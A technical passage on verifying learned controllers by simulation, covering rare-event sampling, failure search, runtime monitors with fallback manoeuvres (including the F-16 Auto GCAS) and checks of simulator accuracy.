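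Engineers should set the acceptance criterion before seeing the simulation results, and it should be a bound on the probability or severity of harm. For example, they might require 95 percent confidence that a car has fewer than one collision per 100,000 miles and fewer than one per million miles at an impact speed above 15 miles per hour.

Autoware would have failed any such criterion. In about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours of computing, Liu and colleagues estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. *TeraSim* (2025) reported 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate, from an earlier campaign on the same simulation platform. The later multiple is half as large mainly because the human rate used for comparison rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles. A criterion based on comparison with human drivers therefore has to specify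 which human crash rate it uses.

### Passing a fixed set of scenarios

Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware a test more like a driving exam, with 14 scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing, and 33 to 99 cases in each. They ran every case three times, and Autoware failed a scenario if it collided even once. It passed six. It collided in 79 percent of rollouts in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. It also failed the unprotected left turn, although it collided in fewer than 3 percent of those rollouts.

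Liu and colleagues chose the number of cases to give 95 percent confidence in a pass, but this figure depends on a strong assumption. They treat each passed case as evidence about similar cases in an area around it, which is smaller if the case is hard. In their example, they set the probability of a hidden failure in that area to zero. Sharifi warns against assuming that a whole region is safe, because similar inputs can produce very different outputs from a neural network. If he is right, passing such a test is weaker evidence than a 95 percent bound from randomly drawn rollouts.

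### The cost of plain random sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to draw N situations at random from the chosen distribution, run each one, and divide the number of failures by N. This is plain Monte Carlo simulation. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy when failures are rare. If the true probability is p, the typical relative error is

ε = √((1 − p) / (N·p))

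For small p, engineers therefore need about

N = 1 / (p·ε²)

rollouts. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10 percent takes 1 / (0.000001 × 0.01), or 100 million. That many rollouts contain about 100 failures, and a count that averages 100 typically varies by about 10. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule for 10 percent error.

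| Failure probability | Rollouts for 10% relative error | Simulated time at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 28 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 116 days |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 32 years |

Showing that the failure probability is below a given bound takes fewer rollouts than estimating it. By the zero-failure rule, 3 million rollouts without a failure are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the probability is below one in a million. But the controller's true failure rate has to be well below the bound for it to have a good chance of passing. Even if the true rate is one in ten million, a tenth of the bound, the controller has only a 74 percent chance of completing 3 million rollouts without a failure.

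### Importance sampling

Engineers can reduce the cost by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Let f(x) be the probability of situation x in real operation, g(x) its probability in the simulated sample, and h(x) equal 1 if the rollout ends in harm and 0 otherwise. The importance-sampling estimate is

estimate = (1/N) · sum of h(x)·w(x) over all N rollouts, where w(x) = f(x) / g(x)

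The weight w(x) is small for situations that engineers have made more common.

Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one of every 1,000 real situations, and the controller crashes in 1 percent of those. The failure probability is 1 in 100,000, so plain sampling would need about 10 million rollouts to estimate it with 10 percent error. Engineers instead simulate 20,000 rollouts and include a cut-in in half of them. They weight each cut-in by its real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, which is 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. About 100 of the 10,000 cut-ins end in a crash, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 20,000, or 1 in 100,000. The error is still about 10 percent, with 500 times fewer rollouts.

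Suppose the controller also crashes in 1 of every 50,000 ordinary situations, perhaps because of glare. The true failure probability is then about 3 in 100,000. The sample contains only 10,000 ordinary rollouts, so there is an 82 percent chance that it includes no such crash. In that case, the estimate stays near 1 in 100,000, a third of the true value, and its calculated error is still about 10 percent. If one glare crash does occur, its weight of almost 2 raises the estimate to about 11 in 100,000, nearly four times the true value.

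The estimate is still correct on average, but the estimate from any single campaign is likely to be badly wrong. If the engineers had simulated only cut-ins, even the average would be wrong. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), on rare failures of language models, warns that the estimate can go wrong in this way even while the sampling produces more failures. A large number of simulated crashes is therefore no evidence that the estimate is sound. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) points out that efficient sampling often has to cover several kinds of failure at once.

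Long rollouts are also difficult because the weights multiply at every step. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a total weight of almost 14,000. In the Autoware campaign, Liu and colleagues limited this growth by changing the behaviour of only one vehicle at a time, the one that posed the greatest threat. They calculated the threat from how likely a manoeuvre was and how likely it was to cause a crash. To estimate the chance of a crash, they used a model of human driving in place of Autoware, so the sampling favours situations that are dangerous for a human-like driver. Autoware may have other weaknesses, which is one reason they also kept some ordinary behaviour in the sampling.

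### An early highway study

O'Kelly and colleagues applied importance sampling to two neural-network controllers in 2018. They simulated six cars on a stretch of Interstate 80 in California, one of them driven by the controller being tested. The other five followed models of human drivers built from recordings of the same road. The sampling method started from ordinary traffic and repeatedly shifted towards the situations that had come closest to a collision. As it did so, the other cars increasingly boxed in the test car, and those behind it approached faster.

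For the controller that used laser range measurements, the researchers compared the result with 1.3 million plain rollouts. These are the estimated numbers of dangerous events per million rollouts, with their standard errors:

| Time to collision at or below | Plain sampling, 1.3 million rollouts | Importance sampling, 100,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 seconds | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 seconds | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 |
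| 0.19 seconds | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 seconds | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 |

For the rarest events, importance sampling had a smaller error than 100,000 plain rollouts, which gave 20 ± 14.1. But the researchers had already used 500,000 rollouts to learn where to sample. If they had used all 600,000 for plain sampling, the standard error would have been about 4.5, half that of importance sampling. The trade-off favoured importance sampling more for the second controller, which used a camera, because learning where to sample took only 20,000 rollouts.

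Three of the four importance-sampling estimates in the table are lower than the plain ones, and the gap at 0.19 seconds is larger than chance would usually produce. For the camera controller, all four were lower. The estimates at different thresholds come from the same rollouts, so they are not independent evidence. Still, sampling that missed some kinds of failure would tend to produce low estimates.

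A year later, Norden and colleagues tested OpenPilot with a different method, multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one rollout in ten comes within two seconds of a collision, one in ten of those comes within one second, and so on for six levels, the final probability is one in a million. At each level, the method keeps the most dangerous rollouts and makes variations of them. They then trained an importance sampler on the failures that splitting found. Plain sampling needed about 100 times as many rollouts as this combined approach for the same precision, even counting the rollouts used for learning.

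They estimated that OpenPilot came within a tenth of a second of a collision in about 1 of every 10,000 rollouts. Each rollout covered about 200 metres, so this is about one such event every 1,250 miles. They checked the result against 160,000 plain rollouts, but these would contain only about 16 such events at this rate, so the check has an error of about 25 percent. Industry practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they already used related methods but found them hard to apply to scenarios with many variables.

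### Searching for failures

Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* separates three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee and Mengshoel, 2018) addresses the second by training a program through trial and error to disturb the simulated environment until the controller fails. The program earns more reward for likely disturbances than for unlikely ones, so it should learn the most likely way to cause a failure.

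Warner and colleagues tried this on the truck software in a simulation where a car cut in front of the truck while the search program added errors to the car's apparent position. They compared adaptive stress testing with a second method, which repeatedly trains a generator of position errors on the most dangerous 30 percent of its attempts. Each method had 1,000 simulated runs for training before the test.

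| Method | Test rollouts | Share that ended in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Trained generator | 300 | 3.1% |

The 94.6 percent measures how good the search program was at causing crashes, not how often the truck crashes. The sequences of errors it used were far less likely than the generator's, and most followed a similar pattern. The generator found fewer crashes, but they were more varied. In four of its nine crashes, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

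Only the plain rollouts support a bound on the crash rate, and that bound is about 0.15 percent. It applies only to the assumed sensor errors, which Warner and colleagues set at the largest that a sensor specification would allow. For a car 50 metres ahead, the typical error along the road was 2 metres. They did not measure the truck's real sensors, so none of these figures can be taken as the crash rate on real roads.

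Sharifi's method searches for the boundary between safe and hazardous conditions rather than for the failures themselves. It evolves two populations, one of driving scenarios and one of outputs from a learned component, such as the positions it reports for other cars. It combines members of both, simulates the result, and keeps the members that help locate the boundary. Two separate populations are easier to search than a single space of all combinations. In a simulated driving test, the method outperformed a standard genetic algorithm. The boundary indicates which outputs are dangerous in which scenarios, so engineers can use it to design a runtime monitor.

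None of these searches measures how often a controller fails. Suppose one controller has a single fault that causes a crash in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts, and another has fifty faults that each cause a crash in 1 of every billion. A search could report fifty times as many kinds of failure for the second controller, although it crashes 20,000 times less often. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because such searches usually cover only a limited part of the failure space, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes.

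The two approaches work best together. Engineers can search for failures first and then make sure their importance sampling covers every kind they found. They should also set aside some simulation runs for plain random sampling, in case the search missed a common kind of failure. Lee and Mengshoel offer a version of their search that looks for situations in which one system fails and another does not. When the controller changes, engineers can use it to find new weaknesses quickly, but they still need new random rollouts to estimate the new version's failure rate.

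## Simulating ahead while the controller runs

A runtime monitor can also run the model forward from the plant's current state in every control cycle. The most important simulation is of the fallback controller, because it shows whether switching to the fallback would still keep the plant safe.

### Checking the escape route

In each control cycle, the monitor carries out four steps:

1. Read the plant's state and the command that the learned controller proposes.
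2. Simulate the plant under that command for one cycle.
3. From the resulting state, simulate the fallback for a fixed time.
4. Pass the command if every simulated state is allowed and the last one lies in a region where the fallback can hold the plant safely for good. Otherwise, trip and connect the fallback.

Hobbs and colleagues call the region in step 4 the backup set. Because the fallback can keep the plant there indefinitely, a rollout of a few seconds is enough to show that the plant would stay safe from then on. The backup set can be small and easy to identify. For a ground vehicle, it might contain only the states in which the vehicle is stopped in a safe place.

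*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a ground rover whose fallback brakes as hard as it can. From speed v, with a maximum deceleration of a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Suppose its maximum deceleration is 1 metre per second squared, and it is driving at 4 metres per second towards an obstacle 9 metres away. It needs 8 metres to stop. The learned controller proposes to hold this speed for another half-second cycle, which would leave the obstacle only 7 metres away. Simulating the fallback from that point ends in a collision, so the monitor switches to the fallback now, and the rover stops 1 metre short of the obstacle.

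A monitor that simulates only the learned controller, two seconds ahead, would pass the same command. In the simulation, the rover travels 8 metres at 4 metres per second and hits nothing. Half a second later, the simulation predicts a collision, but by then the rover would hit the obstacle at about 1.4 metres per second even under full braking.

The fallback check uses only the command the learned controller has just issued, so it doesn't require predicting what the network will do next. It requires a sufficiently accurate model of the plant.

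A simulator also computes states only at separate instants, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the plant could leave the allowed states in between. An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second moves 20 metres between states computed a tenth of a second apart, so a rollout could miss a collision with a thin mast. Engineers can use shorter time steps or enlarge every obstacle by 10 metres, since every point on the path is within 10 metres of a computed one.

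### Why simulating only the learned controller fails

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, prove that looking ahead with the learned controller alone cannot guarantee safety. Their counterexample is a plant with three states, here named start, middle and crash:

| Present state | Next state under the fallback | Next state under the learned controller |
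|---|---|---|
| Start | Start | Middle |
| Middle | Crash | Crash |

Suppose the monitor simulates the learned controller one step ahead. The controller moves the plant from start to middle, which is an allowed state, so the monitor passes the command. Once the plant is in middle, both controllers lead to a crash.

Looking two steps ahead would solve the problem for this plant, but not for one with two middle states in a row. In general, a horizon of N steps is too short for a chain of N middle states. The rollout ends in the last middle state without a crash, so the monitor lets the plant enter the first one, from which it cannot return.

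In the rover example, a horizon of 2.5 seconds would have been long enough, but at 8 metres per second the same rover would need 4.5 seconds. Engineers who simulate only the learned controller therefore have to know how long before the harm it becomes too late to prevent it, and they can't learn that from the rollout.

The fallback check avoids this problem. Suppose the plant starts in a recoverable state. The monitor passes a command only if the next state is also recoverable. Otherwise, it trips, and the fallback takes over in a recoverable state and, by definition, keeps the plant in recoverable states. The plant therefore never reaches a harmful state, provided that the model is correct and the monitor finishes in time.

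Rollouts of the learned controller are better suited to deciding when to give control back. After a trip, Phan and colleagues simulate the learned controller for a number of steps and reconnect it only if the monitor would not trip again during that time. A wrong prediction causes another trip rather than an accident. They used this for a pendulum and an artificial pancreas, and found that the exact number of steps made little difference.

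### The cost of relying on the fallback

Miller and colleagues' second example changes one entry in the table. From middle, the learned controller now returns the plant to start, while the fallback still crashes it. The learned controller can move the plant back and forth between the two states forever without harm. But start is the only recoverable state, so a monitor that protects the recoverable set keeps the plant safe but rejects the learned controller's command in every cycle.

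If a drone's fallback is to climb, the monitor would keep it from flying under a bridge, even though the learned controller might do so without difficulty, because a climb from there would hit the bridge.

The restriction is unnecessary only if the learned controller will get out of the middle state. Engineers usually install a monitor because they can't count on that. They can relax the restriction more safely by adding fallbacks, since a state is recoverable if any one of them works. If the drone could also fly straight ahead as a fallback, it could pass under the bridge. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the F-16's system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine manoeuvres. Systems with several manoeuvres commonly wait until only one still works, then start it just before it is too late.

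### A comparison on simulated vehicles

Miller and colleagues tried to make switching less restrictive by training a neural network to choose between the two controllers. The network earned a reward for each step under the untrusted controller and a large penalty for a safety violation:

penalty = r / (γⁿ · (1 − γ))

Here r is the largest reward for one step, γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that multiplies the value of rewards once for each step of delay, and n is the number of states the plant can be in. The discounted rewards in a run add up to at most r/(1 − γ). A rule that leads to a violation does so within n steps, and the penalty then outweighs all the rewards the run could earn. The best rule is therefore safe if any safe rule exists. In the experiments, the researchers replaced n with the maximum number of steps in a run. With γ = 0.995 and 400 steps, the penalty is nearly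 1,500 times r.

They compared this trained rule with two monitors that looked ahead using only the untrusted controller. One ran simulations from several possible current states. The other used reachability, calculating the regions the system could enter, as verifiers do to prove small controllers safe. Engineers had written the untrusted controllers by hand as formulas, so the experiment tests the switching rules but provides little evidence about how neural networks fail.

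In the first four scenarios below, each figure is an average over three starting conditions. The fleet had one starting condition, and the researchers report no simulation result for it.

| Scenario | Time under untrusted controller: simulation | Reachability | Trained rule | Decision time: simulation | Reachability | Trained rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another (cruise control) | 68% | 15% | 64% | 0.9 ms | 8 ms | 4 ms |
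| Vehicle following a turning leader | 67% | 26% | 50% | 7 ms | 38 ms | 3 ms |
| The same, with an obstacle | 52% | 77% | 52% | 27 ms | 94 ms | 3 ms |
| Aircraft following a leader among obstacles | 66% | 65% | 88% | 366 ms | 185 ms | 3 ms |
| Four aircraft following a leader | – | 54% | 47% | – | 876 ms | 6 ms |

The trained rule left the untrusted controller in charge for longer than reachability did in three scenarios and for less time in the other two. It had a clear advantage over simulation only for the single aircraft. Its decision time hardly grew with the complexity of the scenario, because it only had to evaluate a small network.

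Simulation allowed a safety violation in 2 of 12 runs, reachability in 1 of 13 and the trained rule in none of 13. All three violations happened in cruise control, the only scenario where the monitors checked against the recoverable set instead of the allowed states. The proof rules out violations there if the car starts inside a correctly calculated set, so one of its conditions must have failed. Miller and colleagues consider the violations unsurprising given the three-state counterexample, but that explanation doesn't fit well. In the scenarios where the counterexample does apply, neither simulation nor reachability allowed a violation.

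The evidence that the trained rule is safe also comes more from testing than from the theorem, because the theorem covers the best possible rule and training may produce a worse one. Miller and colleagues selected from the networks that were safe in evaluation, and in one scenario they needed a network twice as wide to get a safe rule. In another 100 randomised runs per scenario, neither the trained rule nor reachability allowed a violation, which gives an upper bound of 3 percent on each failure rate. Anyone who replaces the untrusted controller would have to test the rule again and probably retrain it, whereas the fallback check would still apply.

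### Computing the recoverable set in advance

For the rover, the monitor doesn't need a rollout at all. If d is the distance to the obstacle, the rover can stop in time as long as

d − v²/(2a) > 0

The monitor can calculate this spare distance directly and trip before it reaches zero. The check is again a fixed limit, but on a quantity derived from the physics of braking. A limit on speed alone would have to be low enough for the rover to stop before hitting the closest obstacle it might meet.

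Hobbs and colleagues describe region-based checks, in which the recoverable set is explicit, as here, and trajectory-based checks, in which it is implicit. An explicit set requires little computation during operation, but engineers may be unable to calculate one for a complex plant, and they have to recalculate it when the plant or its surroundings change. With rollouts, they only need to update the simulation, but small errors in the measured state can grow during a long rollout. Engineers can combine the two approaches by calculating as large a backup set as they can, which shortens the rollouts needed to reach it.

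Where there is no simple formula, engineers can look for a barrier certificate, a function h of the plant's state that is negative in every unsafe state. If h is positive, the fallback can keep it positive, so the state is recoverable. (The danger value in Cao and colleagues' monitor works the other way round, with high values for unsafe states.)

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, turn such a certificate into a runtime check. From the present state and the proposed command, the monitor estimates h one control cycle later:

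h after one cycle ≈ h + η·h′ + (η²/2)·h″ + …

Here η is the length of the cycle, h′ is the rate at which h changes, and h″ is the rate at which h′ changes. The monitor subtracts the largest possible approximation error from the approximated value and trips if the result is zero or less. The error bound holds only within the plant's operating range, so the monitor also trips if the plant could leave that range within one cycle.

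Damare and colleagues tested the method on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network with four layers of 128 units controlled the solar panels' inverter. One component of the output voltage had to stay within 3 percent of 480 volts. The fallback was a conventional voltage controller. The control cycle of 3.2 milliseconds left little time for a rollout, but the certificates were polynomials with 41 to 92 terms, which a computer can evaluate quickly.

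With only the solar panels connected, the neural controller brought the voltage to its target in 68 milliseconds on average, compared with 102 for the fallback. The monitor never tripped in these runs, so the researchers tested it with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor tripped at 492.1 volts on average, about three cycles before the voltage would have passed the 494.4-volt limit.

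This shows the check was not overly cautious, but not that it was better than a simple voltage limit. The trip voltage typically varied by only about 0.2 volts between runs, so a fixed limit of 492 volts would have worked about as well. A certificate should have a larger advantage when different faults raise the voltage at different speeds.

The researchers also searched for disturbed inputs that would make the neural controller fail. They found 8, 6 and 5 such inputs in three microgrid configurations, searching from 100,000 starting states for each. All of these inputs caused violations without the monitor, and none did with it. But the search looked for commands that would trip the monitor, so it could not have found a harmful command that the monitor missed. The result does show that these trips were justified and came in time. On average, control returned to the neural controller within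 7 to 19 cycles, depending on how cautious the return rule was.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16's Auto GCAS, in service since 2014, simulates a fallback manoeuvre while monitoring a human pilot rather than a learned controller. According to AFRL, it relies on GPS and a digital terrain map. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up now, and starts that manoeuvre when the predicted path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain.

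*Fruits of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, dates the 2016 rescue to 5 May. Air Combat Command's *Point of recovery* reports that the student's jet was diving in full afterburner. Hobbs and colleagues write that the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" as the jet passed 12,500 feet and again at 11,000. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of his third call, at 9,000 feet. The instructor had recognised the danger when the jet was 3,500 feet higher, but he could not control it from his own aircraft.

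Auto GCAS acts late by design. To find out how late it should act, its developers asked pilots in a 1995 study to dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers measured the time still available at that moment, where zero means a recovery would just scrape the ground. They decided from the results that a recovery started with less than 1.5 seconds available would not count as a nuisance.

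A good trip therefore has to fall within a window of 1.5 seconds. At the average speed of the 2016 dive, the whole window between a nuisance trip and a crash is about 1,400 feet of altitude. Pilots who need to fly very low can select smaller buffers, which give less protection, or turn the system off. One pilot in a study of pilots' attitudes said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off.

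AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the totals at 12 and 13. The system has also been on the F-35 since 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to Super Hornets and Growlers.

These rescues are strong evidence that a fallback rollout can work in service, but they don't show how often the system fails to prevent a crash. AFRL says it can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Checking that figure would require counting the failures as well as the rescues. Ground-collision avoidance is also an unusually favourable case, because terrain doesn't move and one manoeuvre works almost everywhere. A driverless car's monitor would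 also have to predict what other drivers will do.

### Predictive safety filters

Switching to a fixed fallback can be restrictive and rough, as Wabersich and colleagues show with the pendulum described earlier. They calculated a region in which a simple fallback can always keep the pendulum safe. From their figures, this region covers only about 17 percent of the allowed states. By a linear approximation, an ideal controller with the same motor could recover the pendulum from up to about half of them. When a test controller applied full torque, the command switched rapidly back and forth at the edge of the region because each takeover lasted only a hundredth of a second.

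A predictive safety filter replaces the fixed fallback with a search. In each cycle, it looks for a series of commands u₀, u₁, … that meets these conditions:

- u₀ is as close as possible to the learned controller's command.
- Every command is within the limits of the motors.
- Every predicted state is allowed, and the last one is in the backup set.

The filter sends u₀ to the plant and repeats the search in the next cycle. If the learned controller's command can begin such a series, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change that keeps an escape route open. The search can find escape routes that no single prepared manoeuvre would follow, so the filter can leave the learned controller more freedom.

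Once the filter has found a series, another one will exist in the next cycle if the model is correct, because the plant can follow the rest of the old series into the backup set and the fallback can then hold it there. If the search runs out of time, the plant can safely continue with the old series.

The main disadvantage of the search is its complexity. It takes more computation than a single rollout, and engineers have to verify the software that performs it. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can verify a simple, prepared manoeuvre in advance and that people find it easier to understand and trust. On a crewed aircraft, these advantages may matter more than the extra freedom the search allows.

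### Fitting the check into a control cycle

The plant keeps changing while the monitor computes. In Miller and colleagues' single-aircraft scenario, the simulations took 366 milliseconds per decision on a laptop-class processor. An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second covers 73 metres in that time. The same delay would span more than 100 control cycles on the microgrid.

A slow check can still be safe if engineers allow for the delay. The monitor should start its rollout from the state the plant will have reached when the check finishes, and it should not pass a new command before then. Meanwhile, the plant can follow a plan that the monitor has already checked. This reduces performance somewhat, because the learned controller's commands reach the plant later.

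Uncertainty about the current state adds to the computing time. If the plant's position is known only to within a few metres, the monitor has to simulate from many possible positions, and one it left out might still lead to harm. Reachability analysis covers all of them at once, but it overestimates where the plant could go, which makes the monitor more restrictive.

The learned controller can also cause delays. On the microgrid, the neural network ran on a computer off campus, and each exchange with it took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than the 3.2-millisecond cycle, so each command arrived one cycle late. The monitor could still check commands properly because it ran inside the microgrid simulator and tested each late command against the current state.

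### Rollouts in a learned world model

All the rollouts described so far depend on equations for the plant. Engineers rarely have good equations for a robot that folds cloth or cuts tissue, but they can instead train a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's camera will show.

Huang and colleagues' surgical monitor uses such a model, but only to detect when the real image differs from the predicted one, which shows that something has already gone wrong. To forecast harm, a monitor would have to run the model further ahead and judge, usually with another trained network, whether the predicted images show a failure.

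Miller and colleagues' counterexample also applies to these forecasts. If the monitor predicts only the results of the robot's plan, it may allow a command that leaves no way to recover. The monitor also has to predict what would happen if the robot stopped, let go or backed away. A world model trained only on successful demonstrations may predict these fallbacks poorly, because the recordings contain few recoveries from bad situations. Engineers would need to record the fallback from many such situations, including ones in which it fails.

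The backup set is also harder to define. A motionless arm is often safe, but not if it is pressing a blade against tissue, and the camera may not show how hard it is pressing. Without a reliable way to recognise a safe final state, a predicted rescue shows only that nothing goes visibly wrong before the prediction ends.

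## Checking whether the simulator can be trusted

Any criterion that uses rollouts depends on the simulator that produces them, so simulator errors can cause both false reassurance and false alarms. RESCUE's replay check established exact repeatability, but this does not show that the simulator is accurate, because a simulator can repeat the same mistake every time.

### How simulators go wrong

The rover from the previous section, braking at 1 metre per second squared, needs 8 metres to stop from 4 metres per second, and its monitor trips 9 metres from an obstacle. On wet ground, where the rover can brake at only 0.8 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres and hits the obstacle at about 1.3 metres per second, although the monitor's rollout ended safely. If the rover can brake at 1.25 metres per second squared, it needs only 6.4 metres, and the monitor trips at least one half-second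 cycle too early.

Other errors can also go in either direction:

| Source of error | False reassurance | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or misweighted situations | The rollouts leave out ice or glare | Engineers simulate a dangerous situation too often and do not correct for it |
| Behaviour of other people | Simulated drivers always brake in time for the car's mistakes | Simulated drivers never make room for a merging car |
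| Sensors | The controller receives exact positions, as Autoware did | Simulated images look so unrealistic that the controller misreads them |

Training a controller in the simulator adds another problem, because trial and error rewards whatever works there, including anything that works only because the physics is wrong. Suppose simulated fingers can hold a cup by its rim more firmly than real ones can. A controller that tries thousands of grips may settle on the rim. Even if the simulator is accurate for nearly every other grip, engineers who test the controller in the same simulator would never see it drop a cup. They need to repeat the test on the real plant, or at least in a second simulator whose contact physics somebody else wrote.

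Programs that search for failures can make a controller look less safe than it is, because they may find crashes that only a simulator error makes possible. Engineers should check whether a sample of these crashes could happen in reality before they redesign the controller.

### The F-15 in simulation and in flight

NASA's F-15 team checked its simulator against a flight at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, in which the left stabilator locked 7.5 seconds into a manoeuvre. Larson and colleagues fed the pilot's recorded stick, pedal and throttle movements into the simulation and compared the simulated angle of attack, bank angle, rotation rates and neural-network commands with the flight data. They judged the match very good except for the yaw network's command. The mismatch didn't worry them much, because the command was very small and yaw is hard to match even on a healthy aircraft.

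That is reasonable for the aircraft's motion. But the floating limiter's window was only 0.10°/s² in yaw, compared with 52°/s² in pitch, so a mismatch too small to affect the motion noticeably could still determine whether the yaw limiter trips in a simulated run.

The formation flights were less encouraging. Two pilots rated how precisely they could hold position, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), and both gave the healthy aircraft a 2. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report these ratings with the stabilator locked:

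| Stabilator position | Pilot A, networks off | Pilot A, networks on | Pilot B, networks off | Pilot B, networks on (pitch / roll) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| 2° from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| 4° from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes concluded that adaptation brought no consistent improvement, although the pilots generally found the pitch response better. Only pilot B experienced the rocking described earlier, in the two tests he rated 7.

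Pilot A's rating of the first failure improved from 5 to 3 between two test dates, with the networks off both times. He had apparently learned to fly the damaged aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes noticed that the pilot unconsciously moved the stick diagonally during formation flying. This changes how pitch and roll affect each other and may change what the networks learn. They had expected the failure to make the aircraft much harder to fly, which would have left more for the networks to improve.

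They traced the cause to the roll network's dead zone. To find it, they put the weights recorded at the end of each flight into a linear model of the aircraft. The model's roll response was abnormal only in the two tests that pilot B had rated 7. When they set one pitch weight to zero, the roll response looked more normal, but moving the stick sideways caused more unwanted pitching.

The simulator's equations could therefore reproduce the abnormal response once the team had the right weights. But the manoeuvres the team simulated to set the dead zones had not included the kind of flying that produces those weights. The problem was mainly this omission, so a more accurate aerodynamic model would probably not have revealed it.

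### What matching traces leave untested

The stick movements in a replay were the pilot's responses to the real aircraft. They stay the same even if the simulated aircraft starts to rock slightly more, so the replay can't show whether a pilot would calm the motion or make it worse.

The flight controller can also hide errors in the plant model. It steers both the real and the simulated aircraft towards the same desired response, so their rotation rates may agree even if the simulated aerodynamics are somewhat wrong. The error would then appear in the corrections needed to achieve that response. Agreement in the pitch and roll networks' commands is therefore stronger evidence of the simulator's accuracy than agreement in the motion, and the yaw command deserves more attention than its size suggests.

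A short replay also can't show what happens after more learning. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth describes tests in which the team made the F-15 less stable in pitch. In the most severe failure they flew with the networks on, adaptation raised the phase margin, which measures how much extra lag the control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, from 17 to 46 degrees. But when the pilot repeated a series of increasingly rapid stick movements, the networks' weights kept changing and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the desired response more closely, while its stability margin at high frequencies shrank. Bosworth warns that continued adaptation could eventually excite vibrations in the structure.

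The replay and the pilot ratings probably come from different versions of the networks, because Larson and colleagues used an improved version called Generation 2a. The two results therefore do not contradict each other. Engineers can also overlook a handling problem even when their simulator closely matches a recorded flight.

### Measuring the gap

The easiest test is to replay recorded commands through the plant model alone, so that no controller corrects the model's errors. Engineers should compare the simulated and recorded states at the end of the criterion's prediction horizon. If a monitor simulates three seconds of braking, they need to know the error after three seconds of braking, so the recordings have to include the fallback in operation.

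Engineers can turn this error into a margin. With 99 recorded runs, they can apply the conformal rule used earlier for limits and take the 95th smallest error. If that is 0.6 metres, they enlarge every obstacle by 0.6 metres, which covers the error at that time in about 95 percent of similar runs. To cover the whole path, they should apply the same rule to the largest error from each run.

Engineers can also keep a set of possible models. If the rover's recordings are consistent with any braking rate between 0.8 and 1.25, the monitor should assume the worst value, 0.8. For a more complex plant, the worst value may not be obvious. A heavier aircraft, for example, responds more slowly to its controls, but gusts disturb it less. Engineers then have to repeat the rollouts with several models and judge the controller by the worst result. This works only if the real plant behaves like one of the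 models in the set.

To test the complete loop, engineers need paired trials. They run the controller on the real plant, then start the simulator from the same state with the same controller and let it run to the end. Suppose a robot arm makes 200 attempts to put a cup on a shelf, and each dropped cup counts as a failure:

| | Real failure | Real success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated failure | 4 | 6 | 10 |
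| Simulated success | 8 | 182 | 190 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The overall failure rates are close, at 6 percent in reality and 5 percent in simulation. But the simulator predicted only 4 of the 12 real failures. Even allowing for the small sample, it probably misses at least 39 percent of real failures. A runtime monitor that relied on these rollouts would wrongly classify two-thirds of the failed runs as safe.

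Engineers can still use the simulator to judge the average failure rate if they add a margin. Let b be the number of pairs that failed only in reality, c the number that failed only in simulation, and n the total number of pairs. The gap in failure rates and its standard error are

gap = (b − c) / n = (8 − 6) / 200 = 1.0 percentage point

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 1.9 percentage points

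The approximate 95 percent upper bound on the gap is 1.0 + 1.645 × 1.9, or about 4.1 percentage points. If 100,000 further rollouts give a failure rate of 5 percent, the engineers should assume the controller could fail in up to 9.1 percent of real runs. It would pass a criterion of 10 percent but not one of 8 percent. More rollouts would hardly change this, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 real trials.

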